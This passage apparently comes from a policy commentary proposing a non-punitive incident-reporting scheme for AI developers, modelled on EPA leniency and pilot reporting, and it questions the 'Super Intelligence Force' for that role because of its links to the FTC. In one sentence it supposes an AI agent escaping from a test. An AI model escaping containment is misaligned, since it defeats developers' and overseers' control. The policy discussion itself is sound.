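
Both the EPA's policy and the pilots' system limit leniency to violations that have not yet caused serious harm. A similar scheme for AI could cover an agent that escaped from a test and did little damage, while leaving the developer fully liable for a disaster. It would work better if developers reported to a body with no power to punish them, as pilots do. The Super Intelligence Force is poorly suited to that role, because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. 金融界 reports that the commission signalled in the autumn that it might sue AI companies over unsafe products.
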